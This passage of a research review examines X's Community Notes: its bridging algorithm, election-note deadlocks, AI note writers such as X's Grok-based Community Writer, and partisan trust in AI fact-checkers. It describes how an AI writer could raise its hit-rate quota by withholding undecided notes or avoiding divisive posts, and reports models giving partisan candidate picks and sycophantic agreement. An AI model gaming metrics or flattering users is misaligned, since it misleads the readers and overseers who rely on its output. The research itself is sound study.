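Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong as for several notes that X has already published. The comparison covers eight measures, including support and opposition from each side. In a replay of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule added 35,945 notes but missed about a quarter of those X had displayed. In ratings that X's data label as coming from a sample of Community Notes raters, the added notes did about as well as the notes that only X's system published.

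This suggests that X could display many more notes without raters finding them less helpful. The new rule would help less with notes that have many ratings but divide raters, because it still compares each side's support and opposition with those of published notes.

### Elections and other divisive subjects

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined all 1.9 million notes written up to March 2025 and their 135 million ratings. In each of the 13 countries they studied closely, the algorithm's line matched the main political divide among users. The line corresponded mostly to left and right, but in Japan and Brazil it also reflected attitudes towards elites. The algorithm therefore seems to detect the disagreements it is supposed to bridge, even outside the United States, where X developed it.

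The same success makes it hard for notes that touch on those disagreements to pass. The table compares notes about four elections with all notes written during the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes that qualified for display | All notes that qualified for display |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

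By comparison, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation qualified. Notes on posts by prominent political accounts were especially unlikely to qualify. Only 3% of Elon Musk's posts with proposed notes had one that qualified, and the share for Kamala Harris's campaign account was below 0.1%.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call this under-moderation by design, since a factual note can fail just because it is polarizing. But a low success rate doesn't prove the failed notes were factual. People may write more opinionated or careless notes during elections, and the researchers didn't check the accuracy of the notes they counted.

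The first section mentioned NewsGuard's finding that 93.1% of false midterm claims had no Community Note. That figure is a share of sampled posts, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 13 of the posts had notes, which implies a sample of about 188. These figures don't show how many of the posts had an accurate note waiting for approval.

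### The Los Angeles rumour

That missing information is available for a case from June 2026. On the night after the Los Angeles mayoral primary, the Associated Press's automated feed added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates. Sixty seconds later it added the votes for another group, which included the conservative challenger Spencer Pratt. Pratt received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. But somebody took a screenshot between the updates, and posts on X claimed that he had received none of the 24,000 votes.

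In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that made the claim and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes, including some that AI systems wrote, corrected the claim, and eight defended it. None of the 60 reached helpful status, although the correct figures were on the county's website and the Trump administration's own US attorney in Los Angeles had publicly called the claim false.

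A tool that distinguishes deadlocked notes from those with too few ratings classed nearly all of these notes as deadlocked, so a shortage of ratings doesn't explain the failure. DiResta concludes that when one political faction wants to believe a claim, it can veto a basic correction. In the earlier worked example, about two-thirds of the raters on the right would have to withhold approval to veto a note with 50 ratings, and four-fifths to veto one with a very large number of ratings.

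DiResta doesn't report how each side rated the notes, so the veto is an inference. She acknowledges that people who rate a note tend to have seen the post. If the rumour circulated mainly among Pratt's supporters, the notes may have had too few raters from the other side. Either way, the algorithm failed to display dozens of accurate notes about a number anyone could look up.

### Notes that disappear after display

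Notes that win agreement across political sides can later lose it. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes on posts about politics or health were more likely to lose that status, while notes on posts about science or the economy were less likely to.

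Displaying a note brings in new raters. When a note was displayed, ratings immediately began arriving 39% faster on average, and 90% faster for notes that later disappeared. Contributors who usually agreed with the note's writer then rated it more favourably, while those who usually disagreed rated it less favourably. Those who usually disagreed supplied only 8% of the ratings in the eight hours around display.

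Chuai and colleagues conclude that polarized rating, more than poor quality, makes notes disappear. When they reran the algorithm without opponents' ratings, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most. But removing a note's critics would tend to raise its score whatever its quality, and a bridging algorithm needs opponents' ratings. The stronger evidence is that opponents turned against notes citing high-quality websites after the notes were displayed, which they had less reason to do if they objected only to poor notes.

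Some opposition to notes is organised. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that reached helpful status within about three hours. The post's author then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to their Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it had lost that status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the loss. Researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress the notes they targeted.

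A few contributors have a large influence on Community Notes even without coordinating. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small group submits a disproportionate share of the ratings, and that its members are considerably more polarized than contributors in general.

### When note writers know each other's politics

Agreement might be easier to reach if people from both sides wrote the notes together. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 432 participants who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each wrote a note alone on a misleading political post, then discussed it with a partner in an online chat and agreed on a joint version. In randomly chosen pairs, partners could see each other's party.

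On average, experts rated the individual notes 2.9 out of 10 for helpfulness and the joint notes 3.4. Some of that gain may come from having a second attempt, since everybody wrote alone first. But a second attempt can't explain the difference between the two kinds of pairs, because both had one. Ratings improved by 0.76 points when party labels were hidden and 0.16 when they were visible. Ordinary Democrats and Republicans who rated the notes saw an improvement only when the labels had been hidden.

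Visible labels reduced the benefit for same-party partners as well as for opponents, so hostility between the parties can't be the whole explanation. Pairs with visible labels also lengthened their notes less, but this explained only part of the difference.

Mixed pairs had one clear advantage, on posts from Republican accounts, where they improved their notes by 0.78 points, compared with 0.11 for pairs of Republicans. On posts from Democratic accounts, the make-up of the pair made no clear difference. Since this was one result among several comparisons, it should be replicated before a platform relies on it. The finding about labels is stronger, and it supports X's practice of keeping contributors anonymous.

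### Does withholding disputed notes protect trust?

The algorithm's designers knew that it would miss good notes. *Community Notes by X* quotes their 2022 paper, which says they cared more about keeping bad notes out than about letting every good one through, because bad notes could harm the community and its reputation. If the system often displayed partisan notes, people might soon trust it no more than the fact-checkers it was meant to improve on. In a 2019 survey that Bertani and colleagues cite, about half of Americans thought fact-checkers were biased, and Republicans were much more likely to think so than Democrats.

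The Los Angeles case gives this argument some support. If X had displayed every proposed note, readers would have seen eight that defended the false claim alongside the 51 that corrected it. That is a far higher share of bad notes than the *JAMA* reviewers found. A simple majority vote could have been even worse if most raters supported Pratt.

But the evidence that people trust notes doesn't show that they do so because the system withholds notes that lack agreement across political sides. Laprevotte cites research in which people trusted notes more than plain warning labels, largely because notes explain what is wrong with a post. An accurate note would contain the same explanation whether or not both sides had approved it. To test the designers' argument, researchers would have to vary the agreement threshold and measure how much people trusted the system afterwards, which none of these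 studies did.

Withholding notes could also damage trust. Someone who sees the vote rumour without a note can't tell whether nobody wrote one, too few people rated it or the raters disagreed. If they know that X relies on Community Notes for corrections, they may take the missing note as a sign that the claim is true.

Professional fact-checkers could handle the deadlocked cases. DiResta supports Community Notes as a complement to their work, and Chuai and colleagues suggest that experts take the lead on high-stakes political claims. In September 2026, however, Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards replacing its fact-checking programme there, although its Oversight Board had said that notes were not an adequate replacement.

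The two approaches can also work together. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 21.3% of US notes citing professional fact-checks qualified for display, well above the average. The share was higher for right-leaning writers (26.9%) than for left-leaning ones (17.6%). Raters on both sides evidently accept some fact-checks, at least when another user presents them.

The case for withholding a note that only one side supports is strongest when the dispute is a matter of judgement, such as whether a politician's remark was misleading. By displaying the note, X would be deciding a question that has no settled answer. The case is much weaker for a claim about a published vote count, because a platform can link to the official figures without deciding which side's raters to believe.

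## What changes when AI models write the notes?

Volunteers used to write all Community Notes, but by June 2026 an AI system run by X was writing about half of the notes that X displayed. People's ratings still decide which notes appear, and on average people rate AI notes slightly more favourably than human ones. Whether AI notes are also more accurate is unknown, because the main studies measured ratings and did not check facts.

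### How an AI writer gets in and grows

X opened an interface for AI writers in September 2025. Developers can connect any model to it, and the model receives posts that users have flagged and proposes notes on them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues explain the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok.

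A new AI writer first submits practice notes, which no volunteer rates. Software applies three checks to the latest 50:

- At least 95% must have links that open.
- At least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse.
- A small language model trained on past ratings scores whether each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the weakest fifth of helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.

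None of these checks tests whether a note is true. A false note could pass all three if it had a neutral tone and a working link to a page that didn't support it. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 later published notes for people to rate.

After that, an account's daily limit depends on its hit rate:

(helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes

Undecided notes count only in the denominator. X usually calculates the rate over the past 14 days and leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings.

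| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Suppose an AI writer submits 1,000 notes in two weeks, and 200 of them attract too few ratings to count. Of the other 800, raters find 120 helpful and 24 unhelpful, and 656 remain undecided. The hit rate is (120 − 24) / 800, or 12%, which limits the writer to 110 notes a day. If the writer had held back 200 of the undecided notes, the hit rate would have been 96 / 600, or 16%, and the limit would have been 260 notes a day.

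Because a note needs approval from both political sides, a model that pleases only one will accumulate undecided notes and lose quota to models that please both. Competition between chatbots is very different, because a developer can win a user by agreeing with that user alone.

But a model can also raise its hit rate by avoiding divisive subjects. If hit rates matched the display rates in the previous section, an AI writer that covered only the 2024 US election (6.9%) could publish 28 notes a day, and one that covered only scams (39%) could publish 500. The real gap would be somewhat smaller, because the hit rate leaves out notes that few people rated.

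AI writers with a record of helpful notes also get more and newer posts to choose from. New AI writers see only the posts with the most requests for a note, about 430 a day, and half of these are more than ten hours old. The largest list has about 24,000 posts a day, with a median age of three hours. It is open only to accounts whose helpful notes have outnumbered their unhelpful ones by at least 100 in the past 90 days. These accounts can also watch ratings arrive from raters on each side of the political line X draws, and can delete a note that is getting poor ratings.

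### AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. A Grok model searched the web and X for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts, but only 814 posts had both AI and human notes.

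| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Became helpful | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Judged unhelpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |

The human notes were more likely to appear, but they had a head start. X offered posts to the AI writer only after enough users had flagged them, whereas people could write notes immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and X's algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

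Li and Bakker therefore also analysed the 108,169 individual ratings, using X's scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). Their statistical model accounts for some raters being more generous than others.

| Raters | Average advantage of AI notes |
|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.012 |

The researchers say this advantage holds across the political spectrum, but it is close to zero among right-leaning raters and shrinks among the most partisan raters on both sides. Sources may be part of the reason. The AI notes cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes much more often than the human notes, which more often cited posts on X. Right-leaning raters may trust those news and fact-checking outlets less, though the researchers didn't test this.

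Another comparison also found a small but real advantage for AI notes. It used only people who had rated every note on a post, so that each note had the same raters. When the researchers recalculated the notes' scores from these ratings with X's algorithm, AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. Both averages were well below the 0.40 needed for display, partly because each note had fewer ratings. When one person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time. In the remaining cases, the person rated the AI note higher 54% of the time.

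### Why the success rates differ

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports a much more favourable result for AI. The think tank examined seven months of notes up to March 2026, including 31,464 from 24 AI accounts. It found that 18.0% of AI notes were rated helpful, about twice the 8.9% for human notes.

R Street Institute's study probably differs from Li and Bakker's mainly in the choice of posts. R Street compared AI notes with all human notes, while Li and Bakker counted only human notes on posts that their own system had also covered. AI writers receive posts that users have already flagged, but people can write about anything, including posts too obscure to attract ten ratings. Comparing notes on the same posts therefore removes much of the AI writers' advantage.

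About 18% of human notes argue that a post isn't misleading, which the interface doesn't let AI writers do. This explains little of the gap in success rates, because even if X had displayed none of those notes, the success rate for the remaining human notes would be only 10.9%.

R Street Institute prefers to measure quality by the share of notes rated helpful among those that received a verdict, which was 88.8% for AI and 68.5% for people. This measure excludes notes that too few people rated, but it also excludes notes on which the two sides deadlocked, which are the failures that matter most on political subjects. For those subjects, the share of all notes rated helpful is more informative. R Street puts it at 15.8% for AI notes about politics and 5.7% for human ones. That is encouraging for election claims, although the AI writers may again have had easier posts.

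Averages also hide how good the best volunteers are. In *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025), Mantzarlis lists the writers with the most notes rated helpful since September 2025. An AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle led with 174, but these were only 15% of the notes it had proposed. The person in second place had 24% of their notes rated helpful, and another volunteer had 53 of 69 (77%).

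AI writers' success rate may also have fallen as their output grew. AI accounts wrote about 8,100 notes in February 2026. In four weeks of June, X's own AI writer made about 40,000 submissions, many on posts that few users had flagged. According to figures from Miller and colleagues, about 9% of those submissions led to a helpful note, half the rate R Street found for AI writers overall.

### X becomes the largest writer

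Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. It described the people behind AI writers as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Keith Coleman, who oversees the product at X, replied that the growing number of displayed AI notes showed how much people valued them. In October, DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself ran the six dominant AI writers.

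Miller and colleagues had described this system, which they call the Community Writer, the month before. Their figures cover June 2 to 29, 2026.

| | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Proposed notes | 41% |
| Helpful notes | 52% |
| Views of helpful notes | 55% |
| Ratings from volunteers | 22% |

The Community Writer submitted about 1,400 notes a day, nearly three times what one account may publish. The limit applies to each account, and X's team uses several. Other developers can also use several accounts, as Li and Bakker did.

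For each post, the system predicts whether any note is likely to be rated helpful, and usually skips the post if not. Two versions of Grok then research the post and write drafts. One of them was further trained on what people previously found helpful, using a form of preference training. Another customised Grok model estimates whether raters will approve of each draft, and further filters check for repeated mistakes and unsuitable sources. After submission, the system checks the ratings every minute. It can delete a note after only three ratings if the note looks likely to fail.

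All this saves volunteers' time, but it may also direct the system away from the posts that most need a correction. The first prediction takes into account how earlier notes on the same author's posts fared. If the system learned that notes on Elon Musk's posts rarely qualify for display, it might skip his posts, however misleading they were. Miller and colleagues don't report whether the system does this.

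### Are AI writers replacing people?

Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as posts where volunteers saw an AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. That may be true of some posts, but on others perhaps no volunteer considered writing a note.

R Street Institute found that people kept writing 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew, which suggests that the AI notes added to human notes rather than replacing them. But its data end in March, before AI writers supplied half of the displayed notes.

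Later figures suggest that AI notes have replaced some human ones. The daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer joined, and September 2026. If the Community Writer still supplied 52% of helpful notes, all other writers produced about 89 for every 100 that people had produced a year earlier. Some of those 89 came from other AI writers, so people would have written even fewer. Volunteers may have left for other reasons, but a faster AI writer gives them less to do. When the Community Writer and another writer both covered a post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time.

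### Is this still competition among independent models?

Competition among AI note writers is only partly independent. Independent developers still take part, and some have succeeded. Young reports in *World's First AI Community Note* that his system's notes received more than 700,000 views in three weeks. But more than half of the winning notes now come from one company's system, which uses Grok for all its drafts. The system's several accounts look like separate competitors in X's data, but they probably share many errors, as copies of a model and closely related models do.

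Rival systems may also depend on Grok. In Li and Bakker's study, GPT-5 mini wrote the notes, but Grok gathered the evidence, partly because it was good at finding posts on X. If Grok had missed a crucial fact, GPT-5 mini would have been unlikely to include it, even though it was trained separately.

DiResta, who has built an AI writer for election rumours, says that many state and local government websites block automated visitors and that her system can read posts on X only if she pays for access or for Grok. It often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats what an election official has already said in public. The Community Writer follows the same submission rules as everyone else, but its models can search X freely.

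Human raters remain an independent check, because if Grok wrote notes that favoured one party, raters on the other side could block them. But raters can't approve a note that nobody proposes. If the Community Writer corrected one party's false claims more often than the other's, the overall selection could be slanted even though every displayed note was fair. Outsiders can look for this pattern, because X publishes the notes and their ratings, and SpaceXAI has released the system's code.

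Volunteers and rival models can also fill the gaps if enough of them stay. Paying independent AI writers for helpful notes, or giving them free access to posts on X, might increase competition more than admitting more accounts that run on Grok.

### AI as a critic of human notes

Models can also improve notes without writing them. In a 2025 laboratory experiment by Mohammadi and Yasseri, people wrote notes and received feedback from an AI model. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that feedback arguing against a note improved it the most.

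This uses disagreement much as debate does, but earlier in the process. A counterargument shows the writer which objections the other side is likely to raise while there is still time to add a source or remove a partisan phrase. The writer, who knows what the note is meant to correct, can also ignore a bad objection. The experiment is limited evidence about X, because writers there may be less willing to revise and raters may have stronger political motives.

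X reverses these roles in its Collaborative Notes, where a model writes the draft and experienced contributors suggest changes. DiResta found that the tool at first supported the false Los Angeles vote rumour. It had checked that the viral screenshot matched what news sites briefly showed, but not whether Spencer Pratt's votes had arrived a minute later. The tool eventually corrected the note, and X never displayed the wrong version.

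### What ratings reveal about accuracy

Raters also kept the best-known error by an AI writer from being displayed to the public as a note on X, but the false claim still spread. In October 2025, Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note on a video from the news channel MSNBC of a large crowd at the "No Kings" protests in Boston. The note said that the video was from 2017, but it was new, as Columbia Journalism Review reports in *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), citing NewsGuard and the BBC. Contributors could see the proposed note, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on the false claim and later deleted the post.

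Columbia Journalism Review found other AI notes, written during Donald Trump's second term, that said his presidency had ended in 2021 or called him a private citizen. Raters blocked those too. These cases show that AI writers make basic factual errors and that raters catch some of them. The journalists looked for errors rather than checking a random sample, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often either happens.

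The large studies can't settle that either, because they count ratings. Li and Bakker did record raters' reasons. Among raters who found a note less than fully helpful, similar shares called AI notes (24.0%) and human notes (22.6%) incorrect. Fewer called AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4%, compared with 22.3% for human notes), and AI notes also did better on sources. The AI writer's advantage may therefore come from presenting facts better rather than from getting more of them right. Even the "incorrect" label is only a rater's opinion, and a partisan can apply it to a true note.

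A low rating doesn't mean that a note is false, either. In data from the R Street Institute, the most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one. This complaint accounted for half of the unhelpful ratings. Some of these notes corrected jokes. Another was right that a public figure had been at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there.

The *JAMA* review of vaccine notes dates from 2024, before AI writers joined. A similar review could now compare AI and human notes on the same posts, without telling the reviewers who wrote each one. It should include notes that X never displayed. In the Los Angeles case, DiResta found that AI writers produced 13 of the 51 notes correcting the false vote claim, and a study limited to displayed notes would have missed them all.

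## Do people choose and trust the model on their own side?

People tend to prefer the model they associate with their own party, even when they are paid for accurate answers. Their partisanship has less effect on what they believe afterwards. In experiments, correct fact-checks moved people towards the truth even when the chatbot had the opposite politics, and mistaken ones moved them away from it.

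### Who asks Grok and who asks Perplexity

An X user who doubts a post can reply to it, tag Grok and ask "is this true?" instead of waiting for a Community Note. Grok usually posts a public answer within about a minute. In 2025 users could also tag a bot run by Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, for the same purpose. Every request was public, which left a record of who had asked which bot.

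Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity from February to September 2025. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity.

If Republicans simply used X more, Grok and Perplexity would both have attracted mostly Republicans, so some difference between the bots must have mattered. That difference could have been something other than politics. Grok belongs to X, so casual users encounter it first, while people who seek out Perplexity may differ from them in age, education or occupation.

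Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than other posts, as professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters had in earlier studies. Republicans who asked Grok therefore did not get more lenient ratings of their own party's posts. Both Democrats and Republicans also asked more often about posts by Republicans.

Grok's answers in 2025 did not match its right-leaning reputation well. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans rated its answers to contentious questions the most left-wing of the major models released by late that summer. Newer versions may fit the reputation better. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that researchers made Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, while GPT-6.1 Sol chose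 the Democrat in 97%. The consumer apps refused to answer the same question.

### How often the two bots disagree

Renault and colleagues found that when both bots checked the same post, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. They partly disagreed on the remaining posts, about a third of the total.

Leaving out those partial disagreements makes the bots look more alike. Even if every shared rating was a clear "true" or "false", they agreed on at most 79% of the posts where both took a side. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, later found similar agreement when they gave a Perplexity model a sample of posts that Grok had judged in early 2026. Among the posts it could resolve, the Perplexity model agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones.

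Because the bots could agree and both be wrong, Renault and colleagues also compared their ratings with those of human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok matched the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity matched them 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers matched one another only 64.0% of the time, so a mismatch is often a difference of judgement rather than a bot's error. Both bots' rates were still significantly lower than the human rate.

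Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through the API did better than the public bot, and their agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly below 64.0%. Some of the public bot's mistakes may therefore come from how X runs it. A September 2026 revision of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3%.

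Those averages may overstate how well a bot performs during a crisis, when little reliable information exists and many people ask. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes inaccurate and conflicting answers in the first days of that conflict, when fake footage of strikes was circulating. Two people could get different accounts of the same event from the same model.

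### Faster than Community Notes, but with fewer readers

Wack and Warren drew a 10% sample of posts from January and February 2026 in which people used one of four common phrasings to ask Grok to check something. Their main analysis covers 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts.

| | Grok | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Typical speed | 59 seconds after the request | 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok |
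| Coverage of the posts | At least one answer on 83% | A displayed note on 3.3% |
| Can publicly confirm a true post | Yes | No |

The coverage figures are biased in Grok's favour, because the sample contains only posts that somebody had asked Grok about. The sample also leaves out posts that were no longer available by August 2026. Since users often delete posts that receive a note, the real share with a displayed note was probably somewhat higher than 3.3%.

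The difference in speed is harder to explain away. Only 55 of the 968 displayed notes appeared before the first request to Grok. If the rate of reposting halves every six hours, as assumed in the section on Community Notes, about 57% of the reposts after the first request happen before the typical note appears.

Grok answers quickly, but few people read its answers. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, of which 17.8% asked it to verify something. Grok's replies rarely reached anyone except the person who asked, whereas a note displayed on a post reaches everyone who sees the post. About 77% of the users in the sample had asked Grok only once, so most were not regular users of an AI fact-checker.

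Grok can also confirm that a post is true, which Community Notes can't. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in Wack and Warren's sample, but X's rules prevented all of them from appearing. A voter who wrongly doubts a certified count can therefore get reassurance from Grok but not from a note. But only 30% of Grok's answers linked to or named a source. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no support.

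Researchers disagree about whether Grok is drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used Community Notes activity in the three months before Grok's launch as a public bot to project activity for the three months after. Requests for notes, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. Anything else that changed on X in March 2025 could have contributed. Bobek and colleagues found that asking Grok about a post did not predict whether people would later correct it, and concluded that the two systems complement each other.

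Both findings can be true if volunteers lost interest in notes generally, not just on the posts Grok had answered. That loss of interest would matter for political claims because Grok's answers, unlike notes, don't need approval from both sides, and Grok's users lean towards one party.

### Choosing a model when accuracy pays

Records from X can't show why people chose a bot. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) studied the choice directly in *Political identity drives choice of large language models*, an experiment with 1,884 Americans that Törnberg and colleagues summarise. Participants evaluated answers from four AI systems. A random half saw the systems' brand names, and the rest saw neutral labels. The researchers also varied whether people saw political or general-knowledge answers first. Later, participants chose a model to rely on and earned money for accuracy.

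Democrats and Republicans differed by 10.3 percentage points in their choice of model in the initial task, and by 19.9 points in the later task, where they were paid for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude.

The larger partisan gap in the paid task may not be due to payment, because that task also came later, when participants had more experience of the models. But payment didn't eliminate the gap, which isn't surprising if each side sincerely believes its preferred model is more accurate. A Republican who trusts Grok has more reason to choose it when a correct answer earns money, just as readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model favour newspapers that sound plausible to them.

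With a gap of this size, in a simplified market with one model for each side, 60% of people would choose their own side's model and 40% the other side's. This is far from the complete separation of readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's economic model of newspapers.

Participants also tended to stay with a model. Overall, 71% returned to one they had previously preferred, compared with the 25% expected from a random choice among the four. The values in Törnberg and colleagues' simulation imply a rate of about 65% with neutral labels and 77% with brand names. Brand loyalty therefore explains part of the persistence, but most of it remained when people saw only the answers and a neutral label. They may have preferred a model's style, its apparent quality or a political slant they had noticed.

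Collina and colleagues' theorem concerns users who evaluate every model and then commit to one. Heseltine and colleagues' participants compared four models before committing and still divided partly by party, which fits poorly with the theorem. People may be unable to tell from a short comparison which model is most accurate, and so rely on their existing opinions of the models.

### Whose fact-checks people believe

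Choosing a model on one's own side would matter less if people believed accurate fact-checks from any model. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested this with 705 Americans and two chatbots, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, both running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each chatbot was instructed to reflect its side's principles. The left-leaning one searched outlets such as *The Guardian* and *Mother Jones*, and the right-leaning one searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart.

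In the main experiment, 412 people rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, half of them true. They then questioned one chatbot about four headlines and the other about the remaining four, and rated each headline again. Nobody told them the chatbots' politics, but they saw a list of typical sources beforehand and a red or blue badge on each citation. In a second experiment, 293 people chose which chatbot to use.

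Correct fact-checks lowered trust in false headlines and raised trust in true ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the user's. The political distance between user and chatbot made no detectable difference for false headlines, but it mattered somewhat for true headlines that were far from the user's politics. For example, if a Republican read a true headline that flattered Democrats, confirmation from the left-wing chatbot would raise the Republican's trust less than confirmation from a moderate or right-wing one.

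People may therefore be most willing to accept an unwelcome truth from a model they consider their own. If Grok tells Republicans that a vote count which hurt their candidate is correct, it may persuade more of them than Claude would with the same evidence. Choosing models by political side can make people's beliefs more accurate in this way, but only if the favoured model tells its users what they don't want to hear.

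The same openness made people vulnerable to errors. Mistaken fact-checks moved trust in the wrong direction, and even inconclusive ones changed it. People didn't reliably spot a chatbot's mistakes by reading its reasons and sources, even though they could ask it as many questions as they liked.

The experiment is a mild test of partisanship in one respect, because both chatbots began with a verdict and had instructions to cite professional fact-checkers where possible, and neither had a famous name. Renault and colleagues tested the effect of naming the model in a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. The AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their responses split along party lines, which did not happen when they knew it came from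 Perplexity.

The contrast suggests that people react to what they know about a model as well as to what it writes. Many people associate Grok with Elon Musk's politics, while Perplexity has no comparably famous partisan owner. A list of conservative news sources may be a much weaker signal of a chatbot's politics than a famous owner is. So the finding that people accept corrections from the other side's chatbot may not apply to a chatbot they already dislike.

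### What accusations of bias do

People can also learn to distrust a model they had considered neutral. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that trade deficits shrink national wealth. Each person discussed one such belief for three rounds with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful.

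Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. A stronger version of the warning also showed Democrats a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Donald Trump, and showed Republicans one of him with Nancy Pelosi.

| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
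|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Lighter warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Stronger warning | 0.86 | 28% (95% confidence interval 16–40%) |

The stronger warning also cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. A separate message that mentioned bias without giving its direction reduced persuasion less than either warning. People resisted because the warnings suggested that ChatGPT favoured the other party.

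Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more than those who saw no warning. The model's arguments supported the expert consensus. If they had been misleading, arguing more could have been healthy scepticism. The warning's effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, or between strong and weak partisans.

Democrats and Republicans read opposite accusations of bias about the same model, and both accusations made it less persuasive. A politician or a rival company can therefore do this to an accurate model without showing that it is biased. Developers competing for users thus have a reason to call one another partisan. Participants who read an accusation also became less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again, which would leave a rival's model fewer chances to correct them.

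Yet even the stronger warning left 72% of ChatGPT's effect intact. People who had just read that the model favoured their opponents still moved towards its position by an average of 0.86 points. The experiment measured their views straight after the conversation, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

Warnings about flattery seem to work less well than warnings about persuasion. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to the same sycophantic chatbot under different labels, including one warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's intent to persuade them reduced its influence.

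These experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But if the pattern holds, people can resist a model they think is working against them more easily than one that agrees with them. Warnings would reduce the influence of the other side's model but not that of a model that agrees with the user. Labeling every political chatbot could therefore make users more partisan, even if every label were accurate.

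### Asking one model or two

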